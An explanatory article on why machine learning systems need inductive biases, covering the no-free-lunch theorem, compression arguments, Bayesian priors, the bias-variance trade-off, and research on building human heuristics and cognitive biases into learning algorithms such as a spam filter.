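# Biases in machine learning systems: when built-in preferences help or harm generalisation

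## Why every learner needs a bias

In machine learning, a program works out its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, a developer collects thousands of messages, gives each a *label* of spam or not spam, and runs a procedure that searches for a rule matching the labels. The labelled messages are the *training data*. A rule that only reproduces their labels is of little use, because the developer wants it to perform well on messages outside the training data, which researchers call *generalisation*. Training data never cover every possible message, so the procedure needs some way to classify the rest, and any way of doing so favours some patterns over others. Such a built-in preference is a *bias*. A program cannot generalise without one, but an unsuitable bias makes it repeat the same kind of mistake.

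New cases may differ from the old ones. A filter trained on a law firm's mail and then installed in a hospital will process mail with different senders, topics and attachments. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a *distribution shift*, and it can make a rule that did well on new mail at the law firm fail at the hospital.

Most current systems are *neural networks*, long chains of simple arithmetic operations that turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The operations contain adjustable numbers called *weights*, which determine the function the network computes. A large network has billions of them. Training usually starts with random weights and proceeds by *gradient descent*. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or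 lower that error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

Developers train language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network adjusts its weights to predict what comes next in broad data, such as text from the internet. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions. It starts from the pretrained weights, so the earlier data influence what the network learns from the later examples.

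### Four senses of one word

The word "bias" has several technical meanings, and writers on machine learning often switch between them. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) distinguish three in *Why we need biased AI*. They describe what the three have in common as a distortion, a presetting or a deviation from some standard.

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated norm of logic or probability. Psychologists first described these departures in people. For example, someone who reads a positive test result and forgets how rare the disease is commits base-rate neglect. Researchers have long disputed whether the mental shortcuts behind these departures should be called errors. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern to another that fits the training data equally well. Fabi and Hagendorff also list bias in the sense of unfair treatment of groups,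 which is a large subject of its own and is not covered here.

In statistics, *statistical bias* is the gap between an estimator's average output and the true value, where an estimator is any procedure for calculating an unknown quantity from data. This gap can in principle be measured. It is different from an inductive bias, which is a preference among patterns, though an inductive bias often produces a statistical one.

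### Mitchell's argument

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a program with no preference among the rules that fit its data has no basis for classifying anything new.

Suppose the filter uses only three yes/no facts about a message, namely whether the sender is known, whether it contains a link, and whether it has an attachment. These facts can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. A complete rule assigns "spam" or "not spam" to each of the eight cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, or labelings. The training data supply labels for five of the cases.

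| Known sender | Link | Attachment | Training label | Link rule: spam if there is a link | Stranger rule: spam if there is a link and the sender is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| no | no | yes | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| no | yes | no | spam | spam | spam |
| no | yes | yes | spam | spam | spam |
| yes | no | no | not spam | not spam | not spam |
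| yes | no | yes | unseen | not spam | not spam |
| yes | yes | no | unseen | spam | not spam |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen | spam | not spam |

The five labels leave 8 of the 256 labelings, one for each way of filling in the three unseen cases. For each unseen case, four of these labelings mark it as spam and the other four do not. More examples do not break the tie. With seven cases labelled, two labelings remain, and they disagree on the eighth case. A learner that treats every remaining labeling as equally good can therefore reproduce its training labels but can only guess at random on unseen cases.

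A learner with a bias might consider only rules that depend on at most one of the three facts. Only eight of the 256 labelings qualify (always spam, never spam, and for each fact the rule that follows it and the rule that reverses it). Of these, only the link rule fits the training data, so the learner can now classify all three unseen cases. The first and third rows of the table would have been enough, since they already exclude the other seven candidates. The learner's *sample efficiency*, meaning how few examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, comes entirely from the restriction.

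The restriction leads to errors if the stranger rule is the true one. That rule gives the same five training labels, so the learner cannot detect the problem from the data, and it gets two of the three unseen cases wrong. Labelling the remaining cases would not solve this, because no rule based on a single fact matches the stranger rule on more than six of the eight. Fabi and Hagendorff make the general point that the *hypothesis space*, the set of rules that a learner considers, has to be small enough to allow generalisation and large enough to contain a solution.

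### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's argument concerns a learner with no preferences. David Wolpert, a researcher now at the Santa Fe Institute, turned to learners that do have preferences and asked whether any preference is better than another before one knows anything about the task. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that in one precise sense none is. Call the true assignment of labels to cases the *target function*, and count errors only on cases outside the training data. If all target functions are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error. For yes/no labels,

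$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{uniform}}\big[\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen cases}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every algorithm } A.$$

The toy filter shows where the one half comes from. Whatever a learner predicts for the three unseen cases, one of the eight remaining labelings matches every prediction, three differ on one case, three on two cases, and one on all three. The average is 1.5 errors in 3. These counts are the same for a learner that follows the link rule and one that predicts the opposite on every unseen case. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a very similar example, with bowls of oatmeal instead of messages and six of the eight cases labelled.

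One of Wolpert's illustrations compares *cross-validation*, the standard way to choose between algorithms, with its opposite. In cross-validation, a practitioner holds back part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate that makes the most errors. Averaged over all target functions, the two procedures perform equally well. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the general result by drawing a curve for each classifier's performance across all possible distributions. The area under every curve is the same, so a classifier that performs better than average on some distributions must perform worse than average on others.

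If all target functions are equally likely, the label of each unseen case is an independent coin toss, whatever the labels of the seen cases. Unsurprisingly, all algorithms are then equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore treat this seemingly neutral assumption as an assumption that learning is impossible.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the uniform distribution over target functions as a mathematical tool rather than a description of the world. His main point, which does not depend on that distribution, is that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the distribution of target functions it meets. Knowing that the real distribution is not uniform does not tell us which algorithm to use, because a non-uniform distribution could just as well favour anti-cross-validation. On this view, anyone who recommends an algorithm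 needs to argue that the real distribution departs from uniformity in a way that favours that algorithm.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of justification falls instead on whoever averages over target functions, and that Wolpert has not justified his weights. They keep a weaker claim that needs no probabilities over target functions: for any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This claim is safer to rely on. It is enough to show that a bias is unavoidable and that every bias fails somewhere, and it allows some biases to be far more useful than others in the situations that actually occur. They also point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model chosen by the user. The choice of model makes the bias explicit, so one can ask whether the method does as well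 as that model allows.

### Compressible data

If the usefulness of a bias depends on the world, we can examine the data that the world produces. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) do this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argue that real data sets from quite different fields share a kind of structure, so one preference can serve many tasks.

Their measure of structure is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million digits that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 have a very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than to contain the whole list. Short programs are scarce, so strings that short programs can produce are scarce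 too. For a string of n bits drawn uniformly at random,

$$P\big(K(x) \le n - k\big) \le 2^{1-k}.$$

The chance of saving at least 20 bits is therefore at most 1 in 524,288. No general procedure can calculate K(x) exactly, but the combined size of any compressed version of x and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit.

The no-free-lunch theorem treats all target functions as equally likely, which amounts to drawing the labels at random, and random labels are almost always incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels are incompressible too. They used a trained classifier's probabilities to encode the labels, with a standard method that gives shorter codes to more probable labels. A label given probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, while one given 0.5 takes a full bit. They then added the bits needed to store the compressed network and the program that unpacks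 it. The total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two well-known collections of small photographs. For the photographs, they could reject the hypothesis that the labels were random with extremely high confidence.

They then tested how far a single preference can carry. Convolutional networks are designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong together. The researchers took tables from fields such as the prediction of flight delays and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, an arrangement in which neighbourhood means nothing. The networks still classified the rows well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a general preference of neural networks for simple functions, and support the attribution with a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a rule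 h and n independently drawn training examples:

$$\text{expected error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here K_p(h) is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity for the rule h. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to state carries a penalty of about 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples (at δ = 0.01), and about 1.9 points with a million. The formula uses the length of the shortest description of what the network computes, not the number of weights. For the tables turned into images, the limit was close to the error the researchers measured. The guarantee also holds for random labels, but it is uninformative there because no short rule achieves a low training error on them.

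Critics accept most of this but deny that it refutes the theorem. Wolpert notes that an earlier attempt to answer him using Kolmogorov complexity simply assumes a distribution that favours short programs, then finds that some algorithms are better under it, as one would expect from the theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects to calling a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity "Occam's razor". Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits, sounds like a general principle of method, but this preference is a specific and substantive assumption about which models are good. The choice of programming language is part of that assumption. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), with finite data one could choose the language to fit any measure of simplicity.

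The toy filter shows how the choice of language can change which rule is shorter. The link rule is shorter than the stranger rule in an ordinary language, but longer in a language that has a single instruction for "contains a link and comes from an unknown sender" and none for "contains a link". The choice matters less for long strings, because a translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another. But when two rival rules differ only slightly in length, the translator can be longer than that difference. The compression results therefore show that real data sets are nothing like the random ones in the theorem, which makes broadly useful learners possible, but they do not show which of two short rules is right in a particular case.

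### How data outweigh a prior

A preference for short programs need not be an absolute rule. One can write it as a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before the data are seen, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis h after the data D:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

P(h) is the prior and P(D | h), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the observed data if h is true. P(D) is the same for all hypotheses, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

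$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

A uniform prior reproduces Mitchell's tie. If each of the 256 labelings starts with probability 1/256, the eight consistent with the training data end with probability 1/8 each, and the probability of spam is one half for every unseen case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point about uniform priors over functions in general, and criticises the theory for leaving the design of a better prior to humans. Frequentist statistics works without priors, but the paper argues that a preference still enters through the hypotheses that the statistician proposes for testing, one after another.

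Suppose instead that each extra bit of program length halves the prior, and that the link rule is three bits shorter than the stranger rule. The odds then start at 8 to 1 in favour of the link rule. Suppose also that the people who label messages mislabel one in ten. The five training messages leave the odds at 8 to 1, since both rules give them the same labels. Then a message with a link arrives from a known sender, labelled "not spam". This label has probability 0.1 under the link rule and 0.9 under the stranger rule, so the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 8 to 9. A second such message brings them to 8 to 81. If the prior odds had been 1,000 to 1, four such messages would have reversed them. Data can overcome even a strong prior fairly quickly because the prior enters the calculation only once, while the likelihood enters with every example.

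There are two exceptions, and both matter in practice. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, as the stranger rule did for the learner that could consider only one fact at a time. The odds also change only in cases where the rival rules disagree, so a million more messages from unknown senders would leave them at 8 to 1. A filter trained on such mail keeps its initial preference, and the rules give different results only after a distribution shift, when known senders begin to send links.

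### When a distorted estimate is the better one

Statistical bias offers a way to measure what a preference costs and what it saves. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and recording its prediction f̂(x) for one fixed input x. The true value is f(x), and observations y scatter around it with noise of variance σ². The expected squared error is then a sum:

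$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared statistical bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

No learner can remove the error caused by noise, but a strong preference lowers the variance, which is the amount by which predictions change from one training sample to the next. It also pulls predictions towards the preferred answer, which adds statistical bias if that answer is wrong.

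Estimating a single number shows the trade at its barest. Each measurement of some quantity has noise of variance 4, and the usual estimate is the mean of n measurements. That mean has no statistical bias and a variance of 4/n. Now cut the mean in half, which amounts to a crude preference for values near zero. If the true value is θ, the halved mean is on average θ/2 too low, so its squared bias is θ²/4, while its variance drops to a quarter of what it was, 1/n. The table gives the expected squared distance from the true value. (The error in predicting a new measurement would be larger by 4 in every entry.)

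| True value | Examples | Error of the plain mean | Error of the halved mean (squared bias + variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 |

With four examples and a true value of 1, the halved estimate has half the error of the unhalved one. With 100 examples there is little variance left to remove, and the halved estimate's error is more than six times larger than the unhalved one's. Halving helps when n, the number of examples, is below 12/θ², where θ is the true value. For a true value of 1, it helps with up to eleven examples. For a true value of 3, it helps only with a single example, because the preference for small numbers is further from the truth.

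Part of the harm comes from halving the sample mean however many examples there are. Bayes' rule shrinks the mean less as the number of examples grows. If the prior for the true value is a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and the noise is also bell-shaped, the rule multiplies the sample mean by n/(n + 4). At four examples the factor is one half, the same as halving. At 100 it is 0.96, and for a true value of 1 the error is about 0.038, slightly better than the plain mean. For a true value of 3, the prior does as much harm as halving at four examples, but at 100 the error is about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the plain mean.

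Goldblum and colleagues tried the same idea on curve fitting, where common advice is to fit a simple curve to a few points and a flexible one to many. They used a high-degree polynomial in both cases, with a penalty on each term that grows with the square of its degree. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when there were few points, and matched a high-degree polynomial without the penalty when there were many.

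## Human heuristics and their use in algorithms

People also have to judge from few examples, and they bring strong preferences to the task. Many of these preferences are *heuristics*, decision rules that by design ignore part of the available information. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether ignoring information is a weakness or a reason people judge as well as they do. Some researchers now propose copying such rules into learning algorithms.

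Research on human heuristics began with the predictable errors they cause. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three heuristics. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member, so they guess that a shy, helpful man is a librarian without considering how many librarians there are. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When they estimate a number, they start from an available figure and adjust it. Tversky and Kahneman compared these heuristics to judging distance by how sharp an object looks, which usually works but makes things seem too far away in haze and too near in clear air. They considered the heuristics economical and usually effective.

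Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argued that using less information, computation and time can make judgments more accurate, which they called a *less-is-more effect*. They attributed this to simple rules reducing variance while adding some statistical bias. In their view, a biased mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than an unbiased one that uses more resources, and cognitive biases mostly arise when people apply good heuristics in the wrong environment. According to a survey of the field cited in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018), most researchers take an intermediate position and treat the biases as faulty by-products of processes that otherwise work.

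Researchers also disagree about whether most people use these heuristics. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) rejects Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence that they do. The answer matters little for algorithms, because one can test how well a rule predicts without knowing whether anyone follows it.

### Two rules on one table

Take-the-best and tallying are the two rules that researchers have studied most. Both choose between two options by looking at *cues*, features that may favour one of the options. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022) illustrates them with a choice between a rural and an urban home. The table below extends that example with invented numbers. It covers 50 earlier pairs of homes, for which the buyer's preference is known, and one new pair.

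| Cue | Earlier pairs in which the cue favoured one home | Right | Wrong | Validity | Home favoured in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.9 | neither |
| Near museums | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | urban |
| Low price | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.6 | rural |
| Low pollution | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.4 | rural |

*Cue validity* is the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by their total. Ties do not count.

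Take-the-best starts with the most valid cue, good repair. The two homes are equal on it, so the rule moves on to the museums cue, which favours the urban home. It therefore predicts the urban home without using price or pollution. Tallying counts the cues that favour each home, two for the rural and one for the urban, and predicts the rural home. It uses the validities only to determine which direction of each cue counts in a home's favour.

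*Linear regression*, the standard method that uses all the information, gives each cue a numerical weight and adds up the weights for each side. The weights are those that minimise the squared error on the earlier pairs. If a cue does not overlap with the others, its weight here equals its validity. Suppose this holds for repair and museums, but price and pollution favoured one home in the same 20 pairs and pointed the same way in 16 of them. Because these two cues partly repeat each other, regression lowers their weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.56 and 0.06, an adjustment for overlap that neither heuristic makes. The museums' weight of 0.8 now exceeds the other two together, so regression predicts the urban home. Adding up the raw validities would have favoured the rural one, by 1.0 to 0.8.

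Both rules can be written as regressions with fixed weights. Tallying gives every cue a weight of 1, and take-the-best is equivalent to weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the weaker cues together can never outweigh a stronger one. These weights are substantive assumptions about how buyers choose, and the table has too little data to confirm or refute them.

Take-the-best still has to learn the order and direction of the cues. With four cues there are 4! × 2⁴ = 384 combinations. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, gave every combination the same prior probability, updated those probabilities using the data, and allowed for some rate of random exceptions. Their version predicted better than logistic regression, a form of regression for yes/no outcomes, on three of four datasets. On the fourth, about car mileage, logistic regression did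 better except with the smallest training set, probably because the cues are continuous. Two cars almost never have exactly the same weight, so the top cue nearly always decides and the rule rarely reaches the others. When Peltola and colleagues also had the model learn how large a difference must be before it counts, accuracy on the car data rose considerably.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed a set of house prices that earlier researchers had used to show the strength of heuristics. The take-the-best heuristic predicted better than regression with 20 training cases, but worse with 100. To explain such results, Parpart and colleagues asked which prior each heuristic amounts to.

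Their starting point is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the usual squared error:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\,\|w\|^2.$$

Here X holds the cues for all training pairs, y the outcomes, and w the weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as θ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The penalty has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior for each weight, centred on zero with variance η². If σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, then θ = σ²/η², so a narrower prior corresponds to a heavier penalty.

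To obtain tallying, Parpart and colleagues assumed that the direction of each cue is known in advance, and cut the bell curve in half so that no weight can have the wrong sign. They then let η go to zero. As it does, the expected size of every weight approaches about 0.8η, whatever the training data contain. The weights all shrink towards zero, but their ratios go to 1. Only the ratios matter for choosing between two options, so the model makes the same choices as tallying, which weights all cues equally.

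Take-the-best needs a more elaborate construction. The model predicts several copies of the outcome, one for each cue, and can use every cue to predict each copy. With four cues, this gives 16 weights: four that link each cue to its own copy and twelve *cross-weights* that link cues to other copies. The prior penalises only the cross-weights. With no penalty, the model makes the ordinary regression prediction for every copy. With an infinite penalty, each copy depends only on its own cue, and the four remaining weights match the cue validities up to a rescaling. The model then makes the same choice as take-the-best by following the copy with the strongest prediction. If it follows the majority of the copies instead, it becomes the version of tallying that learns cue directions from the data.

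The prior explains only why take-the-best ignores overlap between cues. The heuristic ignores weaker cues because of the rule for combining the copies, and the researchers keep that rule fixed throughout.

Varying the strength of the prior produces a range of models from ordinary regression to a heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tested this range on 20 datasets from earlier research on heuristics. A prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions on all 20, for both constructions. In the half-bell-curve model, this held at every training set size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying in that model, contrary to the older results. The researchers attribute this difference to the model being given the cue directions, which regression sometimes gets backwards when it has to learn them from few examples.

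Gigerenzer and Brighton had claimed that, where less is more, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort. The results contradict this claim, but not the weaker one that a heuristic can beat regression without a prior when data are few. In Bayesian terms, such regression gives the data too much weight, and a heuristic crudely corrects for this by ignoring some of the data.

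However, the argument is hard to apply in practice, because Parpart and colleagues found the best prior by comparing test accuracy across the whole range of strengths, while someone with 20 examples has to choose a strength beforehand. The theoretical guarantee that more information always helps also assumes that the prior is correct.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a partial answer. They replace the zero in ridge regression with the weights of a heuristic:

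$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\,\|w - w_{\text{prior}}\|^2.$$

For a cue that does not overlap with others, has validity v, and has favoured one option in n earlier pairs, the solution is an average:

$$\hat w = \frac{n}{n+\theta}\,v + \frac{\theta}{n+\theta}\,w_{\text{prior}}.$$

In the table, museums have v = 0.8 and n = 10. If the heuristic gives 0.6 and θ is 10, the weight is 0.7. After 1,000 pairs with the same validity, it would be 0.798. With an infinite θ, it would stay at 0.6 however many pairs were observed, which is equivalent to using the heuristic alone.

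Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran this method on the same 20 datasets with 50 training pairs each. Its accuracy held up at every strength of the prior, because even an excessive penalty only reduces the method to a sensible heuristic. Ridge regression towards zero did well overall but fell to chance under extreme penalties. The method lost its robustness when the researchers used regression weights shuffled among the cues as the target, so a non-zero target was not enough by itself. They concede that practitioners using ridge regression may rarely choose such extreme penalties.

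### The proposal to build in human biases

Fabi and Hagendorff draw on the psychological dispute to propose that developers deliberately build human cognitive biases into learning algorithms when data are few and the future may differ from the past. In stable settings such as chess or Go, they expect complex models with plenty of data to do better. They mainly expect the biases to improve accuracy, but also to produce decision rules that people can inspect. Saving effort is a minor part of their case. They admit that the details of combining heuristics with machine learning are unclear.

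They also claim that engineers already do this without noticing. They give three examples, all common ways to prevent *overfitting*, in which a model reproduces chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new cases. One can test the claim by looking at how each method works.

In *early stopping*, a practitioner ends gradient descent before it fits the training data as closely as it can, usually when the error on held-back data stops falling. If a regression on the home data starts with all weights at zero, and each step closes a tenth of the gap between the museums' weight and its final value of 0.8, the weight is about 0.42 after seven steps and 0.796 after fifty. Good repair has twice as many informative pairs, so each step closes a fifth of its gap. After seven steps, its weight has covered 79 percent of the distance to its final value, compared with 52 percent for museums.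 Stopping early therefore shrinks weights towards zero, most strongly where there is little evidence, much as ridge regression does. Fabi and Hagendorff compare it to the limited time people have to decide, although in early stopping every example and every cue contributes to every step.

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step and uses all of them after training. In a linear regression, switching off half the cues at a time and doubling the rest to compensate is equivalent, on average, to a ridge penalty on each weight in proportion to how often its cue favours one option. Ordinary regression gave price nine times the weight of pollution because the two overlap. With dropout, the ratio falls to about 2.2 to 1 because the model has to predict with either cue missing. Dropout thus spreads the weight over more cues, so if it resembles a heuristic,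 it resembles tallying rather than take-the-best.

*Feature selection* discards information by removing some inputs before training. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest using take-the-best to choose which feature to keep. But take-the-best can use a different cue for each pair, whereas feature selection removes the same cues for all pairs. A model that kept only the most valid cue in the table, good repair, could not decide the new pair.

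Of the three methods, only feature selection is a heuristic in the sense of ignoring information. Early stopping and dropout reduce the influence of the data by an adjustable amount, which places them among the intermediate priors that beat the heuristics in Parpart and colleagues' tests. The analogy with human thinking also gives no advice on when to stop or how many units to switch off. Practitioners settle that with held-back data. What the methods share with heuristics is the trade of some statistical bias for less variance, and one can state that without any psychology. (Fabi and Hagendorff read shortcuts in neural networks as heuristics too.)

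Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, reject the proposal outright. They found several human-like biases in language models' answers and consider them dangerous to users. Their counterexample is base-rate neglect in medicine. If a disease affects 10 people in 1,000, and a test detects 9 of those 10 but also gives a false alarm for 89 of the 990 healthy people, only 9 of the 98 people with a positive result are ill. A doctor who neglects the base rate might put the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill at 90 percent and order harmful, unnecessary treatment.

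Talboy and Fuller describe the proposal as a way to speed up machine decisions, but that was never its main point, and Fabi and Hagendorff do say that the right bias depends on the environment. Still, the example shows a weakness in treating "human biases" as one family. Ignoring the base rate amounts to giving illness and health equal prior probability, which removes a well-founded prior, whereas tallying and take-the-best supply one. Evidence that those two rules predict well therefore gives no reason to expect that base-rate neglect will too, so each bias needs to be tested separately.

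### Simple rules in forecasting

Much of Fabi and Hagendorff's evidence for simple rules comes from forecasting. They cite the M4 competition, which compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 time series and found that purely machine-learned methods did poorly. They also cite work by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues on Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated the spread of influenza from 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. A *recency rule*, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, did better than Google Flu Trends.

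Whether a recency rule, which uses the latest figure as its forecast, beats a longer average depends on how the data vary. If the level of flu drifts, so that each week's figure is last week's plus a random change with variance τ², the recency rule has an expected squared error of τ², and no forecast from past figures can improve on that. The average of the last ten weeks has an error of 3.85τ² because it includes outdated figures. If instead the level is constant and each week's figure scatters around it with variance σ², the recency rule has an error of 2σ², and the ten-week average only 1.1σ². Ignoring older figures loses nothing when the level drifts, because the latest figure already contains everything useful in them, but it discards useful data and increases the error when the level is constant.

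The flu comparison also gave the two methods different inputs. The recency rule used recent official flu figures, while Google's system estimated the figures from searches. The result is evidence against Google's system, but it is weak evidence about whether a complex model given the official figures would also have predicted less accurately than the rule.

M4's organisers concluded that combinations of simple statistical methods and machine learning might work best, and the winning entry joined a classical smoothing formula to a neural network. The next competition, M5, ran in 2020 on sales data from Walmart. Its winner averaged machine-learning models made of decision trees, trained on many products together. More recent systems such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are pretrained on large collections of time series and can then forecast a new one without further training. A short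 series still requires a preference from outside its own data, but a model can learn that preference from other series instead of taking it from a hand-written rule. M4's 2018 results therefore cannot show that simple methods are better in general, or that heuristics forecast better than today's machine learning.

### A spam filter with illogical inferences

Fabi and Hagendorff found only two attempts to explicitly build a human bias into a learning algorithm. One combined neural networks with a simple decision tree for granting loans. The other is a spam filter, which Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa (2018) present in *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases*.

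The filter uses two logically invalid inferences that people often make. *Symmetric bias* means inferring "if q then p" from "if p then q". For example, people who know that rain makes the ground wet may see wet ground and conclude that it has rained, although someone may have used a sprinkler. *Mutually exclusive bias* means inferring "if not p then not q" from "if p then q". For example, a boy who hears that he may not play unless he tidies his room concludes that he may play once he has tidied it. This second inference may help children learn words, since a child who knows what a hippopotamus is will not call an elephant a hippopotamus.

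Given "if p then q", the inferences "if q then p" and "if not p then not q" are both nearly right when p and q almost coincide. Suppose 50 of 100 messages are spam, and a feature occurs in 50 messages, 45 of them spam. A message with the feature has a 90 percent chance of being spam, a spam message has a 90 percent chance of having the feature, and a message without the feature has a 90 percent chance of being legitimate. The two inferences are much less reliable for a rarer feature. If the word "casino" occurs in ten messages, nine of them spam, a message with the word still has a 90 percent chance of being spam, but only 18 percent of spam contains the word, and only 54 percent of messages without it are legitimate.

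Most single words are rare in this way, so the two inferences are poor guides to them. If the inferences help a word-by-word filter, it is probably because of the formula that implements them.

Taniguchi and colleagues started from *naive Bayes*, a standard filter that multiplies together the probabilities of the words in a message, as if words occurred independently of each other, once for spam and once for legitimate mail. It then chooses the class with the larger product. For a given word, let a be the share of spam messages that contain it and b the share that do not, and let c and d be the same shares for legitimate mail. Naive Bayes uses a as the word's probability in spam. The new filter replaces it with the "loosely symmetric" formula:

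$$P_{LS}(\text{word}\mid\text{spam}) = \frac{a + \dfrac{bd}{b+d}}{a + b + \dfrac{ac}{a+c} + \dfrac{bd}{b+d}}.$$

The two added fractions turn an ordinary conditional probability into a formula that reproduces both illogical inferences, to a degree that depends on the four numbers. The formula comes from psychology. *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases* (Manome, Shinohara and colleagues, 2021) reports that it accounts for 91 percent of the variation in people's average ratings of how strongly one event causes another, compared with 73 percent for ordinary conditional probability.

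What the formula does to a spam filter becomes clear from the ratio between the two classes. Since a + b = 1 and c + d = 1, the denominator is the same for spam and for legitimate mail, and it cancels:

$$\frac{P_{LS}(\text{word}\mid\text{spam})}{P_{LS}(\text{word}\mid\text{legitimate})} = \frac{a+s}{c+s}, \qquad s = \frac{bd}{b+d}.$$

For rare words, s is close to one half. A word found in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail counts 20 to 1 for spam in naive Bayes, but only about 1.4 to 1 with this formula. If a word occurs in one of 25 spam messages and in no legitimate ones, naive Bayes without any correction would rule out legitimate mail, while this formula counts the word only 1.08 to 1 for spam. The formula acts as a strong form of *smoothing*, the usual practice of adding a small amount to every count so that accidents in a small sample do not dominate. With 25 legitimate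 messages as well, adding one to each count would give the same word a ratio of 2 to 1.

Taniguchi and colleagues tested the filter on two public collections of email. SpamAssassin has 3,900 legitimate messages and 1,897 spam messages; Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. They kept half of each collection for testing and trained on small samples of the rest. In one set of experiments, spam made up 50, 38 or 17 percent of the training messages. In another, they fixed one class at 25 or 100 messages and raised the other from 40 to 240. They compared the filter with plain naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest of 300 decision trees, and a neural network with ten hidden units.

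Taniguchi and colleagues measured success by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of messages it labels as spam that really are spam. They present the scores as curves rather than in a table. In the first set of experiments, the new filter improved on naive Bayes throughout. As spam became scarcer in training, most of the rivals classified legitimate mail better and spam worse, but the new filter did not. In the second set, it lost this advantage. With 25 spam messages and a growing number of legitimate ones, it caught less and less spam, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. An enhanced version, which also weights each word by its share of all the words in a class, had the best F-measure overall. The researchers took this weighting from text classification, not from human psychology.

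Three features of the design make it hard to attribute the result to the illogical inferences. First, the researchers set the prior probability of spam to one half in all the naive Bayes variants, which itself deliberately ignores the base rate. These filters therefore did not favour the more common class, and plain naive Bayes was as stable under class imbalance as the enhanced version. Second, the researchers chose each model's parameters after some trials, without describing a separate set of data for that purpose. Third, they did not compare the formula with naive Bayes under various amounts of ordinary smoothing, which would have shown whether the psychology adds anything.

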